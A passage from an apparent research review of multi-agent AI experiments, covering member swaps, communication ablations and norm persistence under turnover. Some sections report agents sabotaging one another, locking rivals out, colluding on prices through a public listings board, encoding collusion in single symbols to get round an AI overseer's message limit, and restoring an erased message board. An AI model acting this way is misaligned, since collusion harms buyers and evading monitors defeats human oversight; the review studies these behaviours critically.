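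Keppo and colleagues think the program could not interpret the agent's signals. An unfamiliar partner may instead have put the program in situations it had never learned to handle, as happened when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched trained programs. The market's rules and the available profits were the same as for two language models. If these had been enough to produce high prices, the mixed pair should have reached high prices too. It might still have done so with more time, since 1,000 periods is very short for Q-learning.

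### Different models in the same swarm

In the teams that Lu and colleagues studied, changing one agent's model usually had little effect on task success. The way a group works can change much more. Anthropic compared five models by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. All the agents in a swarm ran on the same model. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

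The study measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that each swarm merged, and code sharing, which is how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written. With 80 agents, swarms running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared code.

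Anthropic also varied the instructions. One version told agents only to form teams, another listed which teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. These differences mattered little, and all the games were bad. The pattern of collaboration therefore came mostly from the model. But the software did not enforce any of these structures.

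The model also made a large difference when agents had conflicting goals. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies began sabotaging each other's work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended.

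Groups that mix models have received less study. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used the Stag Hunt game, in which an agent that chooses "stag" earns 4 points if enough others do the same and nothing otherwise, while "hare" always earns 2. The agents chose in turn and saw earlier choices, but the software secretly reversed some agents' choices. Most experiments used copies of one model. A smaller set either mixed GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-8B within a group or gave stronger and weaker models different roles.

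Neither kind of mixed group did significantly better or worse than groups of copies. Over four rounds, the first kind's success rate differed from that of the copies by +7, −9, +4 and 0 percentage points, and the second kind's by +6, −5, 0 and +4. This is weak evidence that mixing makes no difference. In the last two rounds, one run out of 23 is enough to produce a 4-point gap, and Liu and colleagues say their matched data are too limited for a general conclusion.

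The game's rules may also hide differences between models. If a group of five needs three stag choices to succeed and the software reverses four agents' choices, a group that unanimously chooses stag will fail whichever models it contains.

### Members without a goal

The most extreme swap replaces members with agents that aren't trying to achieve anything. Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published the classic experiment of this kind in 1993. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that it grew out of a course on computerised trading. Twelve traders, mostly business students, took part in a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each seller had a private cost for every unit and each buyer a private value. Supply and demand balanced at $82 to $86, and although none of the traders knew this, prices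 soon settled in the low eighties.

Gode and Sunder then filled the same market with 12 copies of a one-line program. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn or maximise anything.

The relevant measure is allocative efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that the market achieves. It reaches 100% when the buyers who value the goods most buy from the sellers with the lowest costs. The random traders reached about 99%, almost the same as the students. Sunder and Gode assumed their software was faulty and spent months checking it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

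A buyer who values a unit at $150 bids a random amount up to $150, while one who values it at $90 bids at most $90. The first buyer therefore usually bids higher and is more likely to trade. Sellers with low costs have the same advantage. In a simplified version of the market, Gode and Sunder calculated that expected efficiency would never fall below about 80%, even with an unlimited number of traders competing for deals that would go to others in an efficient market.

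Gode and Sunder treated the limit on bids as a budget constraint imposed by the market. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that no market could impose it. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have. But the auctioneer cannot know what a good is worth to them, and so cannot stop them from paying more than that. The limit is a rule of behaviour, under which a trader never accepts a loss. Random traders without this rule do not reach efficient outcomes.

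Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that prices settled. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for model traders that use past bids and trades to learn which offers are likely to succeed.

Replacing the traders in a market with ones that avoid losses but do not learn or adapt affected two outcomes differently. Trade remained efficient, so the auction's rules produce efficiency as long as traders avoid losses. Prices were no longer stable, so price stability requires traders who learn or adapt. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the original results and found that they depended crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading procedure.

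A group of AI traders might go on allocating goods efficiently after losing several members. Replacing the traders with random ones would show whether the efficiency came from the auction itself. If the random traders did equally well, the recovery would be no evidence that the group had a collective goal of efficiency.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tried a partial version of this swap. They recreated an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A player earned 7 points if both neighbours in a pair cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing if the other player defected. In the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

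The researchers first filled all 625 places in a grid with one model at a time. Nine models produced markedly different levels of cooperation under identical rules and payoffs, so the rules did not determine how much the agents cooperated. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human data, and the researchers then replaced some of its agents with ones that cooperated at random half the time.

Cooperation still fell early and later levelled off when 20% of the agents were random, so the pattern does not need every member to respond to its neighbours. A group made up entirely of random agents would cooperate about half the time throughout, so the remaining language models must have caused the fall. The result therefore does not show that the rules alone produce the pattern.

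Simulated cooperation rates were closer to human rates when 60% of the agents were random than when none were. The typical gap was about 10 percentage points with no random agents, 11 with 20%, 5 with 60% and 12 with 90%. Part of the improvement at 60% probably occurred because the Llama agents cooperated less often than people did (29% of the time versus 37%), so adding agents that cooperate half the time raised the average toward the human rate.

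Individual Llama agents still followed a different decision rule from people, whose willingness to cooperate depended on what their neighbours had just done. In the grid, after an agent had defected, it responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Two populations can therefore produce similar curves through different decision rules, so a curve that returns after a swap does not show that the new members are doing what the old ones did.

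### Changing the model or changing the rules

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) provides the most direct comparison because it varies the model and the structure of the group separately. Han uses "institution" to mean a set of rules imposed from outside that determine who sees what, which reports count as evidence and how the group stores them.

In one task, a group had to find the right answer among 12 candidates using 16 clue cards. Each card ruled out some answers, and no agent saw enough cards to solve the task alone. The institution was a procedure in which each agent copied out its clues, software checked every copy against the original card, and the valid clues went into a common table. A group running on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with this table beat a 70-billion-parameter model without it by 58 percentage points, using the same number of model calls.

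The number of clues that reached the table explains the gain. When three agents saw two cards each, the table never contained enough clues to identify the answer, and accuracy was 26%. A stronger model could not have deduced the answer from those clues either. When four agents saw four different cards each, the table always contained enough, and accuracy was 100%.

In another task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, so voting and discussion only reinforced it. Checking each claim against the original record put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one.

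A new procedure might help simply because it makes agents work through the evidence again. Han therefore compares each rule with a broken version that keeps the procedure but ruins the information it relies on:

$$\Gamma_I(m) = \tau_I^{+}(m) - \tau_I^{-}(m)$$

Here $\tau_I^{+}(m)$ is the improvement that institution $I$ brings to model $m$ when its information is valid, and $\tau_I^{-}(m)$ is the improvement when it is broken. If $\Gamma$ is zero, none of the improvement is due to the rule itself. In a simulation where some agents had a reason to lie, checking 10% of reports raised accuracy from 27% to 54%, more than giving the agents better private information did. Penalties had no effect when the checks could not detect lies.

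This may help to explain why the chief-executive prompt did so little in Anthropic's game-building swarms. The prompt described a structure to the agents, whereas Han's software controlled what information reached them. Another of Anthropic's experiments fits this explanation. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Putting all the facts in one place therefore helped more than switching models, even to Mythos 5.

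The advantage of a rule can disappear when the model is strong enough. Han tested whether the institution still helped newer models on three further tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot from valid rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, because it could work out the same information from the raw reports. Each comparison used only ten matched cases.

A capable model and a good rule can act as backups for each other. The outcome may therefore stay the same when an experimenter breaks the rule in a group running on a strong model, or switches the group to a weaker model and leaves the rule in place. To find out whether the outcome depends on either, the experimenter has to change both at once, as in a double knockout.

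## What happens when communication is cut?

Han's common table raised accuracy by changing which clues reached which agents. A communication ablation removes some of the information that agents send each other. If the group then does worse, it probably depended on that information. If it does just as well, the agents may have ignored the messages, found the same information elsewhere, or been so alike that they agreed without communicating.

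### Ways of cutting a channel

An experimenter can withhold a channel from the beginning, close it partway through a run, or leave it open and spoil what it carries.

| Cut | What the experimenter does | What a fall in the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No channel in training | Trains agents that never have one | Agents of this kind learn the task less well without messages |
| No channel in the run | Starts ready-made agents without one | The agents cannot find a good enough substitute in the time allowed |
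| Closed midway | Removes the channel after the group has worked together | The group still needed new messages once its habits had formed |
| Blanked | Delivers an empty or constant message | The agents relied on the content, or the blank itself confused them |
| Shuffled | Delivers real messages to the wrong agents | The agents relied on who sent what to whom, or false information misled them |

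Agents that train without a channel can behave differently from agents that lose one after training. Suppose two robots learn by trial and error to pass each other in a corridor. A pair that trains without messages may learn to keep right. A pair that trains with messages may learn to wait for a signal, and if an experimenter then cuts the channel, both robots will wait forever. Their failure shows that they relied on messages, but it doesn't show that the task requires them.

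Agents built on large language models learned to use language before the experiment. If the experimenter tells them that they have no channel, they can plan accordingly, so starting them without one does not break a trained routine. Closing the channel midway is a different test, because the agents may already have made agreements and divided up the work. They can keep using what they remember, so the experimenter has to continue the run until the old messages are out of date.

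### Is anyone listening?

A message can be informative without affecting anybody. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the recipient does. They trained pairs of small neural networks on a game with a new random table of payoffs each round. Both agents saw the table, exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously.

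In an experiment by Lowe and colleagues, agents' messages came to predict their own next actions, which looks like communication. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. Signalling could not benefit any agent under these conditions, yet the link between an agent's messages and its actions was about as strong (0.198 on their scale, compared with 0.202 in normal training). The link was a side effect of using one network for both messages and actions. When each agent had separate networks for the two, it fell to 0.028.

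To measure listening, the experimenter has to change the message and see what the recipient does. Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication. In simplified notation,

$$\text{CIC} = \sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender would send message $m$ in a given situation, and $p(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the recipient takes action $a$ after the experimenter delivers $m$. The average of $p(a\mid m)$ over all messages, weighted by $p(m)$, is $p(a)$. If the recipient acts the same way whichever message it receives, the score is 0. If two messages are equally likely, and the recipient goes left 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other, the score is about 0.53 out of 1.

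The calculation has to treat each situation separately, because a recipient may rightly respond to the same message by going left in one game and right in another, and an average over both would hide the effect. In the trained pairs, messages had practically no influence in 89% of games with two actions per agent and 99.9% of games with eight. Each agent could already learn from the payoff table most of what it could learn from the other's message.

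Lowe and colleagues also warn against removing the messages from trained agents to see whether they do worse. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so an agent that never received an all-zero message in training may fail when it gets one, even if the real messages contained nothing useful. Their measure avoids this problem because it uses only messages that the sender might have sent.

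Groups of language models need the same test because a single model both writes an agent's messages and chooses its actions. An agent that announces it will fix the login page therefore usually fixes it, whether or not another agent has read the announcement. An experimenter could edit the announcement to name a different page and check whether the other agents change their plans.

### Where the loss matters

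*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) puts teams of three agents into a survival game where they explore, mine, craft, trade and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, which one agent starts and another must finish within a short time. The benchmark scores this coordination separately from general progress, each as a percentage of the highest possible reward.

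On the hardest setting, the researchers took away messages, private notes or reasoning, one at a time, from teams running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and on Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model.

| Taken away | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: general progress | Gemma: coordination | Gemma: general progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
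| Private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning (reduced for Gemini, off for Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, coordination fell by 70% for Gemini and 57% for Gemma, a larger drop than either of the other changes caused. General progress, which serves as a control, fell a little for Gemini and rose a little for Gemma. If losing the channel had merely confused the agents, they would probably have mined and crafted less as well. The models had not been trained in this game, so the cut could not have disrupted a code they had learned for it.

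Without messages, the teams seem to have lost a way to assign tasks and coordinate timing. About 41% of Gemini's messages assigned an action to a teammate and 36% dealt with timing, compared with 31% and 22% of Gemma's. Agents are unlikely to act on the same target in the same step by luck. Handovers are easier, because an agent that sees a half-finished job can complete it without being told, and they may account for some of the coordination that survived the cut.

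Messages can be necessary even when every agent fully understands the situation. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk et al., 2026) illustrates this with two agents that must swap places in a narrow corridor with one side cell for stepping aside. The swap works if exactly one agent waits. If each independently goes or waits with equal probability, they collide a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time, so only half of their joint choices are valid. Three earlier methods did about that well even though their agents could communicate, because each agent still made its final choice independently.

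Vyaltsev and colleagues propose having agents exchange their current leanings over several rounds and adjust them before moving. This raised the share of valid choices to 94.8% with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve.

They then tested which part of the messages mattered to agents already trained for larger mazes. Each agent saw only the cells around it and received messages from up to 12 neighbours. Each message contained a learned summary and the sender's current leaning towards each possible move. Removing the summary did limited harm, but removing the leanings made success fall sharply as teams grew. Success fell about as far when agents kept receiving their neighbours' initial, random leanings instead of the updated ones. The agents therefore needed to track how their neighbours' leanings changed.

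In the shuffled test, each agent received messages meant for another agent. Success again dropped sharply, even though the messages were real and in the usual format, so the agents were not just reacting to an unfamiliar blank. But shuffling can do more harm than silence, because an agent may give way to a neighbour that isn't there. The drop may therefore overstate how much the messages helped. Vyaltsev and colleagues point out that these tests show what the trained agents rely on, not how well agents would do if they were retrained without part of the message.

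### Where little changes

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, found that cutting communication had almost no effect in a simpler task. Two agents on a six-by-six grid had to finish on different goals, and could send each other a 0 or a 1 at each step. After training, the researchers replaced every message with 0. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and the average number of steps rose from 4.39 to 4.43. The agents had often received zeros in training, so the replacement messages were familiar inputs.

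Both agents could see the whole grid, including each other and both goals, so messages could add little information. That doesn't fully explain why blanking the messages had so little effect. When Hill and colleagues limited how far the agents could see, success was much lower, but blanking the messages only reduced it from 31.89% to 30.26%. They give no margin of error for either comparison, so the differences could be chance.

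They also offer other evidence that the messages influenced the agents. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% of the time after a 1. Lowe and colleagues warn about this kind of evidence. Both agents saw the same grid, so the positions on it could explain both the message and the move. The blanking test is more informative, and it shows at most a small effect.

Blanking a channel measures only how much agents currently use it, so a channel that makes no difference may carry very little information. On a ten-by-ten grid with limited sight, agents with the one-symbol channel succeeded 30.8% of the time. Agents that predicted their next few steps and sent a summary of this plan succeeded 99.9% of the time. These agents also had a different design, so the richer messages may not account for the whole gain.

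Agents that trained without any channel scored 0.0% on the same grid. Hill and colleagues conclude that the task requires communication, but two agents wandering at random would occasionally land on both goals within the 200 steps allowed, so a score of zero suggests that training went wrong. The score also can't be compared with the 30.26% from blanking, because the blanking test used a smaller grid and agents that could see further.

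### Prices on a public board

Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they used it to match prices to the penny.

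Anthropic describes this as collusion, and the sellers could plausibly have used the board to make up for the lost communication. A seller can raise its listed price and wait for the others to follow, or answer a price cut with one of its own. This is signalling through a shared environment, in which one agent makes a change that others see and respond to.

However, matching prices are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely, because each undercuts the others until all charge barely more than cost. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how high the prices were, and Anthropic gives no price level for the games without a channel. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, that level also varied with the number and type of sellers.

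*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) did report price levels, and the outcome did not persist without messages. Five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds in a double auction, the kind of market Gode and Sunder used. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Everyone could see all bids and asking prices. The sellers could also message one another in ten sessions, but not in another ten.

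Sellers that could exchange messages kept their asking prices above $90 on average, and these prices grew more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. Even the early high prices may not have been the sellers' choice, because the researchers started every session with random asking prices between $95 and $100.

An AI evaluator still found signs of cooperation in the private reasoning of sellers who could not message each other. These sellers seem to have been somewhat inclined to cooperate, but they could not do so successfully using only the public prices. If Agrawal and colleagues had looked only at the reasoning, they might have concluded that collusion continued without messages.

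It is also doubtful that messages helped the sellers. Sellers who could communicate made a total profit of $451 per session, compared with $613 for those who could not, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The $90 benchmark is partly a convention. With equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade, so asking for more than $90 may just be hard bargaining.

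### Losing a channel midway

Agrawal and colleagues also restricted a channel during a session. In some markets, an AI overseer read the sellers' messages, and if it found strong evidence of collusion, every later message was limited to five characters. The sellers often tried to keep colluding by sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which could mean "lower your price", or a tilde, which could mean "keep it the same".

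The average trade price was $86.24 with the overseer and $90.52 without it. The overseer changed the channel, but it also came with a warning from the start that colluding sellers would lose their licences, so the short messages may have had little to do with the lower price. The overseer made almost no difference when the chief executive told sellers in a message that they would be decommissioned if they did not keep healthy profit margins. The average was then $96.26 without the overseer and $96.16 with it, probably because each seller had its own reason to hold out for more.

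Among Cahyono's code checkers, by contrast, fully closing the channel almost ended the forbidden approvals. Agents may also try to restore a channel. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's agents re-established a message board that maintenance had erased, though this was not a controlled experiment.

### Agreement without contact

Agents can agree even if they never exchange a message or see what the others do. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random guesses would match only 1% of the time, yet people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such obvious choices focal points.

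Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer:

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants and $m_j$ is the number who choose answer $j$. If eight out of ten choose one answer and two choose another, the index is (56 + 2) / 90 = 0.64. Multiplying the index by the number of possible answers makes it comparable across questions with different numbers of options. With five possible answers, the result is 3.2, compared with about 1 for random choice.

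The experiment used three instructions: pick an answer, guess what another participant would pick, or try to coordinate with a partner. When asked only to pick, the models had no reason to match, but they agreed with one another more than people did because they shared the same defaults. When trying to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where success depended more on culture.

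The "pick" instruction therefore provides a baseline for other experiments. If agents agree 60% of the time when they have no reason to and 65% when they are trying to, most of their agreement isn't deliberate. An experimenter who measured only the 65% could easily mistake the agents' similarity for secret communication.

More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often produced long arguments and then chose the first answer in the list, which is a poor way to coordinate because the order was random. Asking models for the answer most culturally relevant to people worked better, and raised their coordination to or above the human level. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families.

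The survival game gives some further evidence that similarity helps. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams of different models. All six coordinated worse than the same models had on average in teams made up of copies of one model, by 3.3 percentage points, although five of the six made more general progress. The mixed teams could talk, so messages did not fully make up for the differences between their members.

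Shared defaults help only when agents need to do the same thing. In the corridor, two copies that both prefer to go will collide. Anthropic found a similar problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which reduced their rewards.

### Hiding the environment

If agents still coordinate after losing their messages, an experimenter can hide the shared environment too, to test whether they are coordinating through it. In Anthropic's pricing game, this would mean hiding the listings board, so each seller sees only its own price and sales. If prices still match, the sellers did not need the board. They may have the same defaults, or they may have worked out the same price from the same costs. If prices drift apart, the sellers were probably using the board to coordinate in place of messages.

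Hiding the board also makes it harder for sellers to compete, though, because they can't undercut a price they don't see. A better comparison would show them a board from another run of the same game, which looks normal but contains no information about their actual rivals. This is equivalent to shuffling messages and has the same weakness, since the wrong prices may mislead the sellers.

The experimenter can also adapt the test for listening by changing one seller's price on the board by a few cents, leaving everything else alone and checking whether the others respond. A response shows that they are reading the board, but not that anyone is using it to send signals. To test for signalling, the experimenter could hide one seller's prices from its rivals and tell that seller they are hidden, while still letting it see theirs. If it had been keeping its price high to encourage the others to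 do the same, it would have less reason to continue.

If the sellers' prices match when the board is hidden, giving the sellers different costs would show whether they had all done the same calculation. Running them on models from different families would help show whether they shared a default. Every version should start from the same saved history, with messages off.

### A forum for finding bugs

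Anthropic also compared communicating and independent agents in a search for software security flaws. It gave 45 agents their own virtual machines, a shared forum and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Anthropic assigned the independent agents to particular parts of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

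The group made almost 13 times as many findings as the independent agents, but this difference can't be attributed to the forum alone. The group used 27 million tokens, about four times the 6.5 million used by the independent agents. It could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within the core directories, and about half of the group's findings came from outside those directories.

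Adjusting for these differences removes most of the gap. The group used about 100,000 tokens per finding overall, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. Dividing all the group's tokens by only its roughly 133 findings in core code gives about 200,000 tokens per finding. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on core code. Anderson also takes the result to show similar numbers of findings for the same number of tokens, but this holds only for core code.

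Even the adjusted figures are rough, because the group used some of its tokens to search outside core code. If it used half of them that way, it needed only about 100,000 tokens for each finding in core code. But agents that can choose where to look will probably go for the easiest flaws first, which would make them seem efficient with or without a forum.

Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary because they had only 12 findings in common. The group made 266 findings and the independent agents made 21, so the group found more than half of what the independent agents found, along with 254 things they did not.

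The agents with the forum built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which may well have helped. To find out whether the forum was responsible, Anthropic would have to run the same 45 agents on the same projects, with the same freedom to search, token budget and final judge, but let each agent see only its own posts. The judge would also have to remove duplicates in both versions, since agents that can't see one another's work will often report the same flaw. A further version could show the agents posts from a group working on different software. The agents would still use tokens on reading and writing, and could pick up general advice from the posts, but would learn nothing from them about the code they were searching.

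## Does a collective behaviour outlast all its original members?

Agents coordinate through messages, and newcomers can also learn a group's habits from them. This matters most when members leave one at a time. If one agent leaves a group of four, its replacement joins three agents that already have the habit. By the time all four original members have left this way, every newcomer has had someone to learn from. If all four leave at once, the newcomers have only their instructions, their incentives and any files the old group left behind.

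Newcomers do not always learn from the others, and none did in Cahyono's pairs once the reward had stopped. A newcomer to a larger group sees several members doing the same thing, which may be more persuasive. Muralidharan and colleagues treat the persistence of collective behaviour as a question of AI alignment, because good behaviour in a population of agents has to last as its members change.

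### A norm planted by stooges

The psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published the classic turnover experiment, with groups of people, in 1961. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) describe the design in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. Participants estimated how far a point of light moved in a dark room. The light was stationary, but an optical illusion makes such a light seem to move by a few centimetres. Some members of the first group were secretly working for the experimenters and gave greatly exaggerated estimates. After each round, Jacobs and Campbell replaced one member with a newcomer and counted each replacement as a generation.

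The exaggeration outlasted the last stooge by only about four or five generations, after which estimates drifted back to those of control groups that had never contained a stooge. In a group of four, four more replacements would remove everyone who was present when the last stooge left. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition when each newcomer's own perception contradicts it.

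The experiment is informative because the norm is arbitrary. The control groups confirmed that nobody would arrive at those estimates independently, so any exaggeration in later generations must have come from earlier ones.

Later experiments found that traditions can last longer under other conditions. Mesoudi and Whiten report that when Zucker repeated the study in 1977 with instructions emphasising that participants belonged to an organisation, newcomers copied the norm significantly more faithfully. Usefulness can also help a tradition last. In a task studied by Weick and Gilfillan, groups passed on an effective strategy for many generations but soon dropped a more complicated alternative.

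### Copying one member or several

A toy model illustrates why the number of people a newcomer can learn from matters so much. Suppose each newcomer copies one randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and one in ten of those who copy someone with the norm fail to pick it up. If everyone holds the norm at the start and nobody reinvents it, the share that still holds it after ten generations is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

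Now suppose that each newcomer looks at three members, follows the majority and then copies with the same fidelity. If a share $p$ of one generation holds the norm, the share in the next is

$$p' = 0.9\,(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least two of the three hold the norm. Starting from 100%, the share falls to 90%, then 87%, and settles near 83%. It also settles there from any other starting share above 67%. Below 67%, the norm dies out. A population that starts at 60% is down to about 1% after ten generations.

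Under the majority rule, each newcomer looks at three others and copies what most of them do, so one member's mistake rarely spreads when the other two outvote it. If the share of members following the norm is knocked down from 83% to 75%, it climbs back. This recovery doesn't require any member to know how common the norm is or want it to survive, and the group needs no goal of its own, though an observer might think it was defending its tradition.

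This correction also fails if fidelity drops below 8/9 (about 0.89), because the norm then dies out whatever its initial share. The formula assumes a very large population. In a small group, chance will eventually push the share below the threshold.

### Learning from the members who remain

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested turnover with six simulated agents in an orchard. The agents were Bayesian learners, not language models. They watched one another and updated the probability of each possible rule, assuming that most others followed some shared set of rules. Prohibitions, such as one against taking too many apples, applied to everyone, while obligations applied to particular roles. For example, cleaners had to clean a river once it was more than 30% polluted.

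Each agent had a fixed lifespan, and the ages were staggered so that agents left one at a time. A successor took over the same role, starting with almost no belief in any rule. The prohibition on overpicking survived three cycles of generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but agents collectively forgot all of the obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps.

The difference fits the copying model fairly well. A newcomer could watch five others obey the prohibition, but usually only one other agent shared its role and therefore its obligations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest another possible cause. Agents reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a long job like cleaning the river, which gave successors even fewer examples to learn from.

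These agents kept no notes, and they left because of age rather than poor results, so the founders' rules could have survived only if newcomers learned them by watching the others. However, the designers had given every agent a motive to obey any rule it believed in, so the experiment tested whether knowledge of a rule spreads, not whether newcomers would want to follow it.

*Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used small neural networks that had to invent a language. One network saw an object, such as a solid purple square, and exchanged symbols with a partner that had to work out two of the object's attributes. Both networks earned a reward if the partner got the two attributes right. The population had five networks of each kind, and the researchers periodically replaced one of each kind with an untrained network.

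The schedule had seven rounds of replacement, so always removing the oldest networks left no original members at the end. Populations with turnover nevertheless did better than those without it. On new combinations of attributes, accuracy rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Newcomers succeed sooner with a language that is easy to learn, and a language with separate words for colour and shape is easier to learn than one with a new word for every object.

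It made no consistent difference whether Cogswell and colleagues removed the oldest networks, random ones or mostly the worst performers, so keeping the best members explains little of the gain. The population kept its ability to communicate, but its language may have changed a great deal. The researchers checked whether current members used similar words to each other, since similarity is evidence that newcomers had learned from older members. Finding out whether the founders' language survived would require comparing the last generation's words with the first's.

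### Learning from what others wrote down

People can learn from predecessors they never meet, but it matters what the predecessors leave behind. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs of players earned something only if both chose the same option, though each preferred a different one. Pairs kept to the same convention for long periods when earlier players left advice, but no stable convention formed when newcomers saw only a list of everyone's past choices and earnings.

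With language models, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found that the full record was better than a summary. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In the main experiment, each of eight agents played one life and left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. The agents never overlapped, so no remaining member could teach a newcomer. Liu scored each life from 0 to 5 and compared this chain with three alternatives. These are the results for the model gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where the chain of notes did worst by comparison:

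| How knowledge reached the next life | Average score, lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| Note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Note based on the full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| No change of agent: one agent played all eight lives | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss as long as the successor received the full record. Most of the loss came from agents writing each note from the previous one. A rule that takes several lives to work out is easily lost this way, because an agent that has not yet recognised the rule does not know which observations to pass on. In Schotter and Sopher's game, players had to agree on what to do rather than discover a hidden rule, and a list of past choices was not enough for them to reach agreement.

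Liu also found that a fact that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol and 87% for gpt-6-astra, close to the copying model's fidelity of 0.9. At those rates, copying alone would preserve only about a quarter to a third of such facts over ten handovers. Yet the share of facts that were correct in gpt-6.1-sol's notes rose from 30% to 50% by the fifth life and then stayed there.

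Rediscovery made up for the losses. When a fact was missing from one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes, it appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If agents lose 11% of the facts they have and regain 14% of those they lack, the share of facts they have settles at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, close to the level Liu observed. The amount of knowledge can therefore stay stable while agents forget and relearn many facts, and a fresh group would also discover some of what seems to be inherited.

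Written rules can also carry working habits to a new team. In *Relic* (2026), Du, Zhang and colleagues let teams of coding agents propose rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone changes an interface that others rely on. They then gave the rules to teams of entirely new agents working on a different product, without the old team's code or memories. The new teams passed 25.4% of behavioural tests with no inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

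All the members in that test were new, so it did not examine gradual turnover, but it does isolate what a written record can pass on. Software can also preserve a behaviour by enforcing it. If the system requires a review from whoever holds the reviewer's role, the requirement remains when reviewers are replaced because it was never stored in them. The tests also measured how well the software worked. Better scores suggest that the rules were useful, but don't show how closely the new members' working methods matched the old team's.

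### When success decides who stays

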